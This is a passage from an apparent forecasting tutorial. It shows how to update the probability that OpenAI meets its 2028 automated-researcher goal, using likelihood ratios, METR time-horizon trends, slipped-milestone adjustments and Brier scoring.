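OpenAI announced its research intern on time, which should somewhat raise the estimated probability that it will meet its 2028 goal. The size of the increase depends on how much more likely the announcement was if the goal will be met than if it won't. Suppose a laboratory on course for 2028 would have declared the intern on time in 95 percent of cases, and a laboratory not on course would have done so in 80 percent, since "research intern" was loosely defined. The announcement would then be 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, times as likely from a laboratory that was on course.

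To apply the ratio, the forecaster converts the probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability. A probability of 31 percent is odds of 0.31 ÷ 0.69, or 0.45. Multiplying by 1.2 gives odds of 0.54, which is a probability of 35 percent.

The estimate would have deserved a larger increase if independent researchers had designed the intern's test in advance. A laboratory that was behind schedule might then have had only a 45 percent chance of passing, compared with 90 percent for one on schedule. That ratio of 2 would raise the estimate to 47 percent. Early success can still come from the easy part of the work, as it did with DARPA's self-driving scout.

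#### A slipped interim goal

Suppose a company plans to spend 10 months on a prototype and 20 months turning it into a product, for a total of 30, but the prototype takes 16 months. The company could keep the original date, which leaves 14 months for work it expected to take 20, or move the date to month 36, which restores the 20 months.

In either case the forecaster should ask what ratio the remaining work would need:

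required ratio = time left ÷ time originally planned for the remaining work

For month 30, the required ratio is 14 ÷ 20, or 0.7. The weapons curve gives F(0.7) as 16 percent, down from 39 percent at the start. For month 36 the required ratio is 1, and the chance is back to 39 percent. (All these figures are before allowing for c.)

The chance of finishing by month 30 is 16 percent whether or not the company admits the delay. The same reasoning applies to a **fixed date whose interim tests have slipped**, such as the one for the Air Force's nuclear cruise missile. The forecaster should use the tests to estimate how much time and work are left, and ignore whether the sponsor still stands by the date.

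Even 16 percent may be too high, since a project that was slow once may be slow again. The prototype's ratio was 1.6, while the median for the class was 1.15. A forecaster who weights the two equally would expect a ratio of about 1.4 for the rest of the work, which lowers the chance of finishing by month 30 to 9 percent.

### Combine the announcement with other evidence

Some forecasters already have an estimate from other sources before they read the announcement. They can treat the announcement as one more piece of evidence, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability:

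new odds = old odds × (chance of the announcement if the date will be met ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose the forecaster starts at 20 percent, and the announcement is 1.5 times as likely if the date will be met as if it will be missed. The starting odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives 0.375, which is a probability of 27 percent.

The 1.5 can come from a track record. If laboratories meet a third of their announced dates, the odds that an announced date is met are 0.5. If comparable capabilities that nobody announced arrive by similar dates a quarter of the time, their odds are 0.33, and 0.5 ÷ 0.33 is 1.5. The quarter is a plausible guess, because nobody has measured that rate. The rate could even be higher than a third if laboratories tend to announce dates for the capabilities they find hardest, in which case an announcement should lower the forecaster's estimate.

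#### A starting estimate from trend data

The best-known trend for this purpose comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of the tasks that the model should complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, but many readers mistake it for how long a model can work alone.

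The horizon's growth rate is uncertain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling every four months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an average of one doubling about every seven months from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, she relied mainly on that slower trend to predict 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks after the previous leader. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low. But the 95 percent range for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of the jump was poorly measured.

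The stricter test for an automated researcher requires a month of work, or about 167 hours. A forecaster could start from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours. Newer models are stronger, but METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

A forecaster can also start from the figures OpenAI published on its own agents on 18 November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That is close to a 50 percent horizon of three hours.

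| Starting point | 167 hours, doubling every 4 months | 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks: 12 hours, February 2026 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
| OpenAI's research tasks: 3 hours, November 2026 | October 2028 | April 2030 |

Only one of the four dates is before the deadline, and another is just after it. OpenAI's agents would have to double their time horizon about every 11 or 12 weeks to get from three hours to 167 hours by March 2028. On this evidence, 20 percent is a reasonable starting estimate, though other estimates are reasonable too.

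The two rows differ so much partly because METR's tasks, some of which come from RE-Bench, are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the internal figures with estimates that extend METR's scale to newer models using their scores on other benchmarks. At 80 percent success, the estimated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implies.

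Part of that gap arises because METR times human experts who come to each task with little background, and they need longer than an employee who knows the code. A 12-hour task on METR's scale might take an OpenAI researcher an afternoon. The goal is about OpenAI's research, so the row based on OpenAI's own tasks should get more weight.

#### How far to trust the trend

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in timing the human experts could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings and would move the dates in the table by only five to eight months.

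A bigger problem is that each doubling may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast early growth may have come from crossing this easier range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, which makes extending the trend line more reasonable. But few of the tasks are long enough to show whether that pattern holds for tasks that take about a month.

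The trend is also weakest on judgment, the ability that separates a researcher from an intern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system that can't tell a useful experiment from a useless one would fail the test for an automated researcher, however long it could work.

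Other evidence points to an earlier arrival. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI abilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, perhaps less than a year away.

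OpenAI chose the March 2028 date in October 2025, at the end of the slower period in that comparison, so it may not have planned for as much acceleration as has since occurred. That is a reason to go above 20 percent, but it is hard to say how far above, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and OpenAI may be accelerating at a different rate.

#### Avoiding counting the same evidence twice

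An announcement partly summarizes evidence that the forecaster may already have. When OpenAI announced its goals, Pachocki described progress by the length of the tasks that models could do, as METR does. If OpenAI only extended that trend to the level of a researcher, and the forecaster had already done the same, the announcement would add no new evidence. The ratio should then be 1, and the estimate should stay at 20 percent.

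The forecaster should therefore ask how surprising the announcement is to someone who already knows the trend. OpenAI probably based its date partly on METR-style data, which the forecaster already has, and partly on private results. The forecaster can roughly allow for this overlap by raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 (they already had all the same evidence) and 1 (they had none of it). With a power of one half, a ratio of 1.5 becomes about 1.2, and a probability of 20 percent rises to 23 percent instead of 27.

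Other pieces of evidence also overlap. METR's two November publications measure many of the same improvements, so a forecaster who has adopted the four-month doubling because progress has sped up should not also add the full effect of Anthropic's acceleration. The research intern and OpenAI's November figures both reflect how well OpenAI's agents do the company's work.

The 35 percent estimate from past schedules, which allows for elapsed time and the intern, already uses the announcement, because the planned time comes from it. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 would count the announcement twice. The forecaster can instead compare this estimate with the 23 to 27 percent from the trend and the announcement. A simple average is about 30 percent. If the estimates had been 35 and 5 percent, it would be better to find out why they differed before averaging them.

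### Checklist

1. Write down the exact event, who will judge it and what happens if the developer changes the wording.
2. Record the first announced date and the day of the announcement.
3. Choose the reference classes before calculating anything, and check whether each record includes projects that never finished.
4. Estimate c, the chance of "never", and calculate the chance of arrival by the announced date and by at least one later date.
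5. Repeat the calculation with another class and another c, and publish the range.
6. When a milestone slips, recalculate from the time and work remaining, even if the official date stays the same.
7. List the sources behind each estimate and cross out any that appear twice.

### Scoring the method

A forecaster can test the method by applying it to every new announcement from a fixed list of companies and recording the probabilities before anyone knows the results. Dullaghan could not measure calibration for most predictions about cultured meat because few came with a probability. The test should include dull promises as well as famous ones, and someone else should judge the outcomes.

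The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the date is met and 0 if it is missed, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 33 percent scores 0.11 if the date is missed and 0.45 if it is met.

The laboratories' 15 scored promises allow a first trial, since the weapons curve did not use them.

| Forecast for every promise | Average Brier score |
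|---|---|
| 90 percent (trust the date) | 0.54 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 |
| 33 percent (weapons curve with c = 0.15) | 0.22 |

Trusting the dates scores very badly, but the method scores only slightly better than giving every promise a 50 percent chance. If laboratories keep a third of their dates, and the promises are independent, about a dozen results would be enough to show that a 33 percent forecast beats a 90 percent one. Showing that it beats a 50 percent forecast would take about 130. Forecasters should therefore collect scores for years before using them to adjust c or σ by a few points.

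Scoring each promise at later dates too gets more evidence from it. With c at 0.15, the weapons curve gives a 59 percent chance of arrival within 1.5 times the planned time and a 73 percent chance within twice that time, which would be about 9 and 11 of the 15. At least 7 had arrived by the first point and at least 9 by the second. That is a little slower than the curve implies, but 15 cases are far too few to reject it.

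A forecaster who records a range along with the middle estimate can also learn something before the deadline. Cotra gave a one-in-five chance that the best time horizon would be above 40 hours by the end of 2026, and a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15. Within weeks, a model reached an estimated 12 hours, so she could see ten months before the deadline that the low end was probably wrong.
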